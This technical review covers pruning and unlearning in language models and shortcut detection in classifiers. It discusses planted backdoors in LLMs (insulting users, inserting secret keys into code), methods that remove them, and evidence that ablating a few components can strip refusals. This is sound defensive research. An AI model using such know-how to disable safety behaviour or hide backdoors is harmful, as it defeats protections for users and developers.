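Safety behaviour needs its own test because it can depend on a small part of the network. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) cite earlier evidence that removing a few neurons can seriously weaken a model's refusals, and they fine-tune models to depend less on any small group of neurons. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) tested a method that chooses which parts of the model to skip for each input. At a pruning ratio of 0.3, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 35.3% of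 the requests it should have refused. This fell to 21.6% when the method protected circuits important for refusal. However, *Pruning for Protection* reports that pruning can make models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

A small test can easily miss losses of this size. Suppose that on a 500-question test, a pruned model gets 25 questions wrong that the original got right, and 15 right that the original got wrong. Its accuracy is 2 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 4.5 points to a gain of 0.5. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data don't show that the models are equivalent. To claim that pruning lowers accuracy by at most 1 point, an engineer would need an interval that excludes larger losses. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits the evidence that compression papers offer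 for such claims and provides statistical tools for testing them. Engineers should apply the same standard separately to rare cases and refusals, for which a test set often contains far fewer than 500 examples.

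## Removing a behaviour by removing or editing components

Engineers who prune a model for size try to preserve its behaviour, but the same operations can also deliberately remove something, such as a person's private data, a dangerous skill or a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The cleanest way to remove what a model learned from certain documents is to delete them and retrain. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls a removal exact if the result is indistinguishable from a model retrained this way. Exact removal takes too much computation for large language models, so developers edit the trained model to approximate it. The removal is then hard to verify, because an edit may delete the knowledge or only stop the model from expressing it.

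### The procedure and its tests

To remove a behaviour, an engineer first collects a forget set, with examples of what should go, and a retain set, with examples of what should stay, including skills close to the target. The engineer then locates the components that seem responsible for the behaviour, edits them, and checks whether it is gone. This check needs several question formats, since a model that no longer answers "What is the capital of Canada?" may still answer yes when asked whether it is Ottawa. The engineer also tests neighbouring skills for damage. Finally, the engineer runs a relearning test, briefly retraining the edited model to see how quickly the lost ability returns.

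Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, combine these requirements into one criterion. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $\theta$ the edited ones. The edit succeeds if

$$\Delta U(\theta;\theta_0) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{a,f}\, M_f\big(a(\theta)\big) \le \tau$$

where $\Delta U$ is the loss of abilities that should stay, $a$ ranges over attempts to restore the target within a fixed budget, $f$ ranges over question formats, and $M_f$ is the model's score on the target in format $f$. The maximum makes this a strict test, because a single format or a single retraining run that brings the ability back is enough to fail the edit.

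The relearning test matters most when the developer publishes the weights. A company that removes a backdoor from a model it runs itself has no reason to train the backdoor back in.

### Four kinds of edit

The simplest edit sets the output of chosen components to zero. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used it to find attention heads that one skill depends on. Large models have thousands of heads, so instead of testing them one by one they switched off random groups, recorded the accuracy each time, and fitted

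$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ lists the accuracies, $\beta_0$ is the accuracy of the intact model, $\Phi$ records which heads were off in each trial, and $x$ holds the estimated effect of each head. A penalty on the size of $x$ pushes most effects to zero. The search needed up to 50 times fewer evaluations than testing heads individually. Switching off as few as five heads cut performance on the chosen skill by up to 60% and left unrelated skills largely intact.

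The equation assumes that the effects of separate heads add up, which is false for redundant parts. Switching off random groups can still reveal effects that single ablations miss. If an analyst switched off each unit of the earlier two-unit network in half the trials, both units would get an estimated effect of −0.5, whereas single ablations gave zero. Bair and colleagues also found that a model reduced to its task-specific heads performed poorly, which means that much of the processing behind a skill happens outside those heads.

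A more selective edit is to switch off features. In SHIFT, a 2024 method by Samuel Marks and colleagues, a person looks through the SAE features that influence a classifier and ablates those that are irrelevant to its task. They applied it to a classifier that predicted professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender, because gender and profession coincided in its training data. Ablating the gender features greatly reduced that reliance. Removing knowledge from a general model is harder than stopping one classifier from using a cue, and later attempts to do this using features have had less convincing results.

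The third edit removes a direction from the weights. If a behaviour shows up in the activations along a unit vector $b$, the engineer replaces each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with

$$W' = (I - bb^\top)W$$

No output of $W'$ has a component along $b$. Subtracting the component along $b$ from the activations while the model runs has much the same effect, but the weight edit is permanent and adds no computation.

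Unlearning by gradient steps is post hoc in the sense that it starts from a finished model, although it uses more training. The simplest version, gradient difference, minimises $L_{\text{retain}} - L_{\text{forget}}$, so the model gets worse at predicting the forget set and stays good at the rest. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on a layer's activations $h$ instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert h(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert h(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2$$

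The vector $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets its length, $h_0$ is the original model's activation, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. Training moves the activations on forget texts towards this random vector and is meant to leave those on retain texts unchanged.

### Removing a backdoor whose trigger is known

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes an experiment with six backdoors planted in each of two models with about four billion weights. When a trigger appeared, the model insulted the user, refused an ordinary request or inserted a secret key into code. At each layer, the researchers computed a steering vector $b$, the backdoor direction, from the difference between triggered and ordinary responses.

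This direction overlapped with the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Projecting it out of the weights therefore weakened refusals too. Their method, NEEDLE, first estimates four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix $R$. It then changes the output only outside those directions:

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^\top)\,b$$

As a two-dimensional example, suppose that refusal points along (1, 0), the backdoor points along (0.6, 0.8), and a component writes (1, 0), which is pure refusal. Ordinary projection turns this output into (0.64, −0.48) and loses more than a third of the refusal. NEEDLE turns the original output into (1, −0.75), which keeps all of the refusal and has no component along the backdoor direction, since 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. However, NEEDLE changes the output more, by 0.75 instead of 0.6. The change grows as the two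 directions get closer, and the edit becomes impossible if the backdoor direction lies entirely within the span of the refusal directions.

NEEDLE edits the middle and late layers in order, and after each layer it corrects any remaining drift in the refusal activations. The table shows what each step contributed for one of the insult backdoors in Gemma-3-4B. The last column gives the rise in the harmful response rate, in percentage points.

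| Edit | Attack success | Rise in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor direction removed | 5.5% | 14.01 |
| One refusal direction preserved | 2.0% | 11.62 |
| Four preserved, all layers edited in one step | 3.0% | 7.10 |
| Full method | 3.0% | 5.83 |

Extending the edit to the early layers removed this backdoor completely and cut the rise in harmful responses to about 2 points, but it also increased the loss of general capability from 0.2% to 4%.

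On average across the six backdoors, NEEDLE reduced attack success from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen, and each model lost less than 1% of its capability. Four defences based on further training mostly left attack success between 28% and 69%. One of them reduced it to 5% in Gemma, but also reduced the model's capability by almost 15% and raised the rate of harmful responses by nearly 20 points.

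NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that make the model refuse, where attack success in Qwen was still as high as 15.5%. For these backdoors, the two directions nearly coincide. Harmful responses in Qwen fell by 3.7 points on average, but only because of one backdoor. Across the other five, they rose by about 1.2 points.

Kim and colleagues assume that the defender already knows the trigger. Someone who knows an exact trigger phrase could also filter it out of the input, so a weight edit is most useful when other people will run the model or when the trigger can vary.

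### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

If nobody knows the trigger, auditors can try to reconstruct it, as Arazzi and Nocera (2026) do for image classifiers in *LoRA as Oracle*. They train a small add-on to the model to favour each class in turn. A class is suspicious if it needs only a small change that aligns well with the existing weights, because a backdoor may already have built a shortcut to it. They then search for the smallest patch that makes the model assign ordinary pictures to that class, and train the add-on to label patched pictures correctly. If the search finds no compact patch, they briefly retrain on clean pictures instead.

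With a fifth of the training data poisoned, this approach ranked the target class first in 86.7% of cases. In those cases, the trigger still worked on the repaired classifiers 19.9% of the time on average, compared with about 32% after either of two pruning defences. The medians were much closer, at 9.7% for the repair and 9.3% and 12.8% for pruning, so most of the difference in averages comes from a few hard cases. Subtle attacks are still a problem, as the method found the target class in only 42% of tests on one dataset when 1% of the data was poisoned, even when allowed several candidates.

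Another option is to prune broadly and hope that the backdoor fails before the model's general abilities do. The reasoning is that fine-tuning plants a backdoor in a few components, while general abilities are spread over many. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a large collection of backdoored language models. For one kind of backdoor, which stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, removing half of the attention heads cut the average success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the MLP layers cut it to 7%. The models kept roughly three quarters of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

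Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so a fall from 58% to 44% loses about two fifths of a model's advantage over guessing. The backdoor did weaken faster than general ability, but the margin is smaller than it looks from the raw scores, and few people would deploy a model with such losses.

Pruning clearly did not remove a second kind of backdoor, which made the model's answers strongly negative. Removing half of the heads or MLP layers reduced the backdoor's success rate from 46% to 26%, about in proportion to the loss of general ability. At 90% sparsity, its measured success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU accuracy fell to chance. A model that damaged may no longer write coherent answers, so the highest figures are hard to interpret.

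### Switching off one route after another

The most favourable evidence for removing a behaviour by ablation comes from *From Latents to Wires* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The engineer describes in words the target behaviour, such as a model's claim about its own identity, and supplies a few prompts that elicit it. A language model marks the words in each response that first establish the behaviour. A technique related to the logit lens then scores attention heads and neurons by how strongly they pushed the model towards those words, and the procedure tries switching off the highest scorers. It then reruns the prompts and repeats the process on any response that still shows the behaviour.

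The removal had to be repeated because the behaviour came back in other forms. When Jin and colleagues switched off the components that made Qwen3.5-4B give its name as Qwen, it named Alibaba, the company behind Qwen, instead. Removing every form of the claim took 41 rounds, with 115 components switched off. The method then switched components back on, starting with those that had the lowest scores, as long as the claim did not return. Only 38 had to stay off.

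In all 14 runs on language models, the target behaviour disappeared on both the prompts used in the search and separate test prompts. Removing claims about the model's identity, knowledge cutoff or context length usually did little harm to performance. In four of the six runs without written reasoning, benchmark scores stayed within about a point of the original.

Removing a behaviour harmed the model much more when many components produced it. Jin and colleagues planted a watermark by training a model to answer a simple comparison wrongly whenever the prompt contained a certain phrase. When the training changed eight neurons in one layer, switching off one of them removed the watermark. When they planted the same watermark in three layers, the final edit needed 148 components, and the model's score on a test of following instructions fell from 79.5 to 64.5. Removing one kind of refusal from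 the same model lowered that score by 23 points. Jin and colleagues suggest that developers who publish weights could protect safety behaviours by spreading them through the network.

These results are encouraging for small, well-defined behaviours, but the test sets were tiny. The claims about identity and similar facts had three test prompts each. If such prompts were a random sample, a target that appeared in none of the three responses could still have a true rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. For the behaviours with ten test prompts, the limit is 26%. The main experiments also tested only the edited models' responses and did not retrain the models to see whether the behaviour returned.

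### How later components compensate

The self-repair seen earlier in GPT-2 happens within a single run, with no retraining. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures it on the task of supplying "Mary". The correct name normally scores 2.57 points above its rival, and removing the three main heads changes that gap by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

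On this account, the backups are dormant until the main heads fail. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes that the compensating parts were active all along and were working against the main component. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of the main component's signal, with 1 for the intact model, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal. The contribution of a later part $r$ to the right answer is then

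$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −2. In the intact model, this part contributes −1, which pushes against the right answer. When an engineer removes the main signal, the part contributes +1. The part follows the same rule in both cases, even though the change looks like a backup switching on.

The evidence comes from four models that judged whether statements were true. Of 81 later neurons and similar units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between. In GPT-2, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven had negative slopes.

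The disagreement matters in practice because measurements of the intact model miss a fully dormant backup but could reveal a part that already opposes the main component. An auditor can also get some warning from the weights, because the size of the slope was correlated with how closely a part's input weights matched the main component's output. The two accounts may hold for different components.

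### Knowledge that the model no longer volunteers

Removing knowledge or a skill is harder than removing a trigger or a stock phrase. Proud and Fram, of the AI company Reflection, tested removal methods on models with up to eight billion weights. They used geography, the programming language Perl and facts about films as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. No method removed a target both selectively and durably.

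An edited model can fail one kind of question about a fact and pass another. In the deepest of the RMU edits, accuracy at ranking possible completions of a geography fact fell to between 47% and 60%. But when the model was asked whether each candidate was correct, and the candidates were ranked by its probability of answering yes, the true answer came first every time. All 24 RMU edits for geography also exceeded the study's limit on damage to other abilities.

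Models trained to refuse the geography questions refused all 159. A weaker model then proposed answers, and the refusing models judged each one. When the true answer was on the list, they picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model. But over all 159 questions they were right 83.7% of the time, slightly below the 85.2% from taking the weaker model's most common answer. The refusing models still had the knowledge, but on these easy questions extracting it gave no improvement over using the weaker model alone.

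The unlearning objective helps explain this. RMU trains the model only to make activations on forget texts look meaningless at certain layers, which can be achieved by blocking access to a fact without erasing it. *Representational Inertia* (2026) tested RMU models by feeding the original model's early activations into the later layers of the unlearned one. Accuracy on the forbidden questions returned to the original level when the switch came at layer 6, even though two of the edited layers still ran afterwards. The later layers could evidently still use the knowledge, but this doesn't prove that the unlearned model had kept it, because the original model's activations may have supplied it. A direction computed from the unlearned model alone recovered part of the lost accuracy, which is better evidence that some of the knowledge had survived.

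### Relearning tests

Relearning tests have a similar weakness. Retraining on the forget set improves even a model that never knew the material, so the results should be compared with those of a model trained without the forget set. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made this comparison using a set of invented authors. Models unlearned by three common methods, including gradient ascent on the forget set, quickly recovered the facts. The paper's own method, DareU, slowed the recovery but did not match the model retrained without those facts. *BLADE* (2026) reports that one pass over the forget set also weakened the unlearning achieved by its own method and a strong competitor.

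Researchers can avoid most of this problem by retraining on related material that doesn't contain the answers. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which forgotten knowledge resurfaced after retraining, sometimes on data only correlated with the forget set. For a broad skill, such as using a programming language, researchers can retrain on very few examples, because a handful of programs can't teach the whole language.

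Proud and Fram had Qwen3-8B write Perl programs and counted how many passed automatic checks. They wanted to cut the Perl pass rate by at least half while lowering the Python and Bash pass rates by less than 10 percentage points each.

Applying RMU to all 36 layers made the skill collapse too suddenly to stop at the right moment. In one run, the share of solved problems declined slowly from 94% to 46%, then dropped to 11% within six training steps. In three of five later runs, RMU damaged Bash too much before Perl reached the target. The same happened in all five runs with Bash added to the retain set. Perl and Bash are similar languages, so the model probably uses many of the same weights for both, which would make it hard to damage one without the other.

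Editing a single early layer lowered performance more gradually. The failed programs still looked like Perl, and all five runs reached the target within the damage limits. But after retraining on only eight examples, every model recovered at least half of the performance it had lost, so the edit had probably disrupted the skill without erasing much of it.

Rounding can distort these tests in both directions. Developers usually train models with 32-bit weights but often release them in a 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits. Near a weight of 0.0123, neighbouring 16-bit values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of less than half that disappears when the developer saves the model. In early runs, two gradient methods made Perl solutions less likely, but the effect was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies. Rounding can also erase the recovery from retraining. After the gentlest retraining,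 82% of the recovery was gone in the 16-bit version, which could make a weak removal look durable. Stronger retraining kept almost all of its effect, so rounding does not prevent retraining from restoring the behaviour. This is another reason for the engineer to run every test on the version that people will use.

### Whether it helps to locate the knowledge first

A tool can correctly show where a model retrieves a fact without showing where to edit it, so locating facts may not help if unlearning fails because it changes the wrong weights. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that the place where causal tracing, a form of activation patching, locates a fact barely predicts where editing it works best. More recent results vary by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares where facts are located with where editing works best, across the layers of two models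 that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other, although different ways of locating facts agreed closely in both.

Proud and Fram tried four ways of locating knowledge and found no clear advantage over edits that targeted no specific location. No tested setting of Goodfire's method for splitting weights into parts removed facts from a small model without other damage. A related method lowered accuracy on film facts from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it harmed neighbouring facts. Plain RMU lowered accuracy by about 70 points, but that edit was not checked for damage.

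The third method, PISCES, edits weights along SAE features for a concept, and the edited models resisted relearning better than RMU models did. However, in a control that applied the same edit to randomly chosen features, several models also resisted relearning. The resistance may therefore come from the type of edit, and finding the right features may have contributed nothing.

The fourth method reset the vectors for the names of people and places, which reduced recall of the associated facts to 6%. Copying in vectors from another model restored recall to as much as 82%. But the same copying also raised recall from 3% to 60% in a model trained without those names, which means that much of the recovered knowledge came from the copied vectors.

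Nobody in these experiments knew where the model really stored the facts. For *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which the storage locations were known. They took models with one and seven billion weights and trained them on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups were to be forgotten and three retained.

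They then measured how precisely each unlearning method targeted the weights that held the details to be forgotten, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise existing method was SimNPO, which trains the model to make the answers it should forget less likely, and it scored 0.515. For comparison, they ran simple gradient difference on only the weights known to hold the details. This version scored 0.915, removed the details about as well as SimNPO and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

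Knowing the location also made the removal of email addresses more durable. Boglioni and colleagues retrained the edited models on the details of other invented people, then asked up to 200 times for each forgotten address. Models edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, two methods that choose where to edit, leaked a large share of the addresses. Those edited with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those edited with the version given the true locations leaked the fewest. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO was just as resistant as that version, so precision isn't the only way to make an edit last.

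The experiment shows that locating knowledge accurately can help when it sits in a limited set of weights. Ordinary training does nothing to confine it to such a set, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that what a model memorises may not be very localised. For sensitive data, they suggest confining memorisation to chosen weights during training, but this is not a post-hoc method. For existing models, Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning alone can't support a claim that published weights are safe.

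## Checking that a model relies on the right evidence

Engineers can remove a behaviour only after someone has noticed it, and shortcuts are easy to overlook because they raise a model's test scores. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives the typical example of a classifier meant to recognise a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Every patient with the condition in its training data also has a chest drain, a tube inserted to treat it, so the classifier can score well by detecting drains. If 90% of the collapsed lungs in a test set had drains, a classifier that detected only drains would find those 90% but miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

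Held-out data from the same source can't reveal that a model relies on a misleading cue, because the cue predicts the answer there too. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a 2018 study, tested a network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems. The network had a 0.931 probability of ranking a random pneumonia case above a random healthy one when the test set mixed both systems, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the individual systems. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients by how common pneumonia was at their hospital scored 0.861 on the mixed set. Within a single hospital, that rule would score 0.5 because it treats every patient alike.

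A check for shortcuts has four steps:

1. Ask someone who knows the subject which cues are acceptable, and list the invalid ones that seem likely.
2. Find out which cues the model uses, for example with attribution maps or a search through its features.
3. Alter a suspected cue, leave the rest of the input alone, and see whether the answer changes.
4. Test the model on data where the cue and the answer come apart, such as collapsed lungs without drains and drains without collapsed lungs.

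For the third step, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a score for a classifier $f$, a cue $c$ and the class $j$ that the cue goes with:

$$\mathrm{SC} = P\big(f(x + c) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big)$$

$x$ is an input without the cue, and $x + c$ is the same input with the cue added. A score of 0.9 means adding the cue changes nine in ten predictions other than $j$ to $j$.

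The fourth step is harder when few examples separate the cue from the answer. *SpurLens* (2025) sorts the images of a class by how strongly a cue appears in them, then compares accuracy on the 100 strongest and the 100 weakest. It found accuracy gaps even in simple classifiers built on the image encoder of Qwen2-VL, a model that takes images and text, but the size of the gaps varied a lot between classes.

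### Horses and a photographer's tag

Researchers often call this problem the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to the questioners' facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

The best-known machine example comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019). *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds hand-designed image statistics into a linear model. Both were tested on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Averaged over the 20 categories, the network's average precision was 72.1%, against 60.0% for the Fisher vector classifier. But on horses they were almost level, at 81.60% and 80.45%.

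Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, the credit-dividing method described earlier for pruning, to trace each prediction back to the pixels. Most of the credit went to the horse and rider for the network, but to the lower left corner for the older classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's copyright tag in that corner, which nobody had noticed in almost a decade. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older classifier labelled it a horse.

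The network also had a shortcut: it relied on image borders to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers missed this when they inspected its attribution maps by eye, but found it with SpRAy, a method that groups the maps for a whole category by similarity, so that each cluster should correspond to one way of reaching the answer. For the older classifier's horses, SpRAy found four clusters: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; tags in upright pictures; and tags in wide ones. For the network's aeroplanes, one cluster centred on the borders. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded each picture by repeating its edge pixels, which usually gave aeroplane pictures a plain blue band. Padding the pictures differently strongly affected the network's output.

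### COVID-19 and the source of an X-ray

In 2020 many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models of this kind using two datasets. The first combined 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital. The second took both positive and negative images from one region of Spain, which should have made the sources more alike.

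DeGrave and colleagues report that models trained on either dataset were nearly perfect on held-out images from the same dataset and much worse on the other one. The probability of ranking a positive image above a negative one fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other, so the models lost roughly 50% to 60% of their advantage over random guessing. Simpler models did no better. The gap also persisted when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

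The attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges and the letters marking the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between sources, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. They also moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images. The table gives the model's log odds that the patient had COVID-19, where 0 means even odds.

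| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positive image gets the negative image's letter | 10.00 | 4.37 |
| Negative image gets the positive image's letter | −13.86 | −0.01 |
| Negative image has its shoulders moved | −11.24 | −4.77 |

The second change raised the estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost one half. After the first change, the probability was still about 99%, so the letter was only one of the cues. As a control, the researchers made 1,000 similar changes with random patches of the same size, and for each row at most four had a larger effect.

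They also trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. The resulting counterfactual images show what would have to be different for the classifiers' answer to change. The network altered the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but also the letters and the image borders. Because it learns how the two groups of images differ, not how the classifiers work, its changes are only candidates for the cues the classifiers use. But the classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the other class, which suggests that most of the cues they used were among those changes.

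Even the scores on the second dataset may be too high. In both datasets, patients' positions differed in similar ways between positive and negative images, and networks can recognise a patient's sex on X-rays from new hospitals. A model could use such cues to do well at a hospital that was not in its training data. Testing at another hospital is therefore not enough unless the suspected cue is uncorrelated with the disease there.

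### Searching all of a model's components

SemanticLens makes the second step less dependent on looking in the right place. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use it to build a searchable index of a model's neurons. For each neuron $k$, they collect the images that activate it most, usually 30, and crop them to the part responsible. They pass this set $E_k$ through a version of CLIP, a model trained to give pictures and their captions similar vectors, and average the results:

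$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x \in E_k} F(x)$$

where $F$ is CLIP's image encoder. A user can then type a phrase such as "palm tree". CLIP turns it into a vector $\vartheta_t$, and each neuron receives the score

$$\cos(\vartheta_t, \vartheta_k) - \cos(\vartheta_0, \vartheta_k)$$

where $\vartheta_0$ is the vector for an empty description. Subtracting the second term removes the similarity that any text would have. A relative of layer-wise relevance propagation then measures how much each neuron contributes to a given prediction, since a model may represent palm trees without using them to decide anything.

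To audit a class, the user lists valid and invalid concepts, then checks which list the important neurons match. Dreyer and colleagues did this for the class "ox" in ResNet50v2, a widely used image classifier. Some important neurons matched curved horns or short, rough fur, but others matched palm trees, carts and Indian people, because many training pictures showed farmers working with oxen.

They then generated pictures that contained these cues but no ox. When a picture had only one cue, the model's "ox" score was almost always lower than for pictures of real oxen. When pictures had all three, "ox" was among the model's top five answers more than half the time. An auditor who tested each cue separately could have concluded that none of them mattered.

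In 26 other classes, at least some of the important neurons always matched invalid or background concepts, such as snow for "shovel" and children for "screwdriver". This shows that such cues are common, but not how often they cause mistakes, because a model that gives some weight to snow may still recognise a shovel in a garage.

In a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, Dreyer and colleagues found neurons for valid signs of the disease, such as irregular streaks, but also for rulers, plasters and reddened skin. They tried switching off 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer and, separately, retraining the model on images with these artefacts added at random. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on images without artefacts, but only retraining made the model much less sensitive to them. With the neurons switched off, a red tint still cut accuracy on harmless lesions by more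 than 20%. This drop is surprising because the model had treated red skin as evidence that a lesion was harmless. An artificial tint may affect the model differently from naturally red skin, so the test could be measuring a slightly different cue from the one the search found.

The index is also subject to CLIP's limits. A neuron that responds to two unrelated things gets an average vector that may match neither, and Dreyer and colleagues found many such neurons in VGG-16, an older network.

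### Cues that nobody suspects

A search for palm trees works only if someone thinks to look for them, and Adebayo and colleagues designed an experiment to study this problem. They trained classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. They counted a classifier as faulty if its score on the formula above exceeded 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1.

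Attribution maps found visible tags in pictures, but they often highlighted the tags even for classifiers that did not rely on them. The table shows how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. A value above 0.75 means high similarity, and unrelated images score close to zero.

| Method | Bone age, faulty | Bone age, sound | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
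| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On dog breeds, the maps were about as likely to point to the tag when the classifier ignored it as when it relied on it. Some of these methods highlight sharp edges even in networks with random weights, and a tag has sharp edges, so a bright spot on a tag is by itself weak evidence that the classifier relies on it.

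An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may look only at pictures without one. On such pictures, three of the four methods gave noticeably different maps for the faulty and the sound bone-age classifiers, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. But an auditor rarely has a sound copy of the model for comparison, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

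Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a classifier is to a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the maps. When the researchers tested only medically valid concepts, TCAV gave statistically indistinguishable results for faulty and sound classifiers.

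They conclude that explanations can confirm that a model relies on a visible cue the user already suspects. The user can check this by explaining predictions for the class associated with the cue, on inputs that contain it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some post-hoc methods may also detect unknown shortcuts.

The horse tag and the aeroplane padding are consistent with the experiment because both cues, though unsuspected, were present in the pictures that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined. An auditor who runs attribution over the whole training set is much more likely to find such cues than one who inspects a few clean examples. Because of the false alarms, the auditor must then alter the cue to check whether the model relies on it.

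### Widening the list of suspicions

Another reply is to have software suggest far more cues than a person would. SemanticLens partly does this, because neurons that match neither list stand out. In the ox audit, Dreyer and colleagues first found the neurons for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks this way. No label fitted these neurons, so someone looked at the images that activated them.

Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, screen about 20,000 common English words together with medical terms. A CLIP-style model rates how well each word fits each image. For each word $k$, a linear regression then finds the direction $v_k$ in the target model's activations that best predicts those ratings. The word's importance is the average rate at which the model's answer changes along that direction:

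$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \langle \nabla_{a_i} S,\; v_k \rangle$$

where $a_i$ is the activation for image $i$ and $S$ is the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant". With so many words, some would look important by chance, so the method repeats the analysis on resampled images and accepts a word only if its p-value is below 0.05 divided by the number of words.

Using the gradient matters when the auditor's images differ from the training data. Suppose a model ignores the letters on X-rays, but most X-rays of pneumonia patients at the auditor's hospital have the same letter. A method that looks only for correlations between image content and the model's answers will wrongly report the letter as a cue. Janizek and colleagues tested this with 60 models trained on simple shapes, in which one feature was evidence against the answer in the training data but tended to occur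 with it in the auditor's images. Their method identified the direction of that feature's effect correctly 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a purely correlational method. In a separate test, their method's scores did not track the true effects of features based on position, such as left versus right, which ordinary attribution maps show well.

Agents can also search for cues without any access to a model's internals. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes an agent that proposes a cue, generates or edits images to test it, and records the model's scores. The agent then predicts which new images will score high or low, and starts again if the predictions fail. In one run, it first concluded that a model relied on educational settings to recognise teddy bears, then revised this to children playing with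 the bears. Its accuracy improved over successive rounds on 130 object detectors with planted cues. Each detector's score dropped when a second detector failed to find the cue, which is a more clear-cut rule than ordinary training is likely to produce. On ordinary models, the agent found that CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crossings to detect pedestrians.

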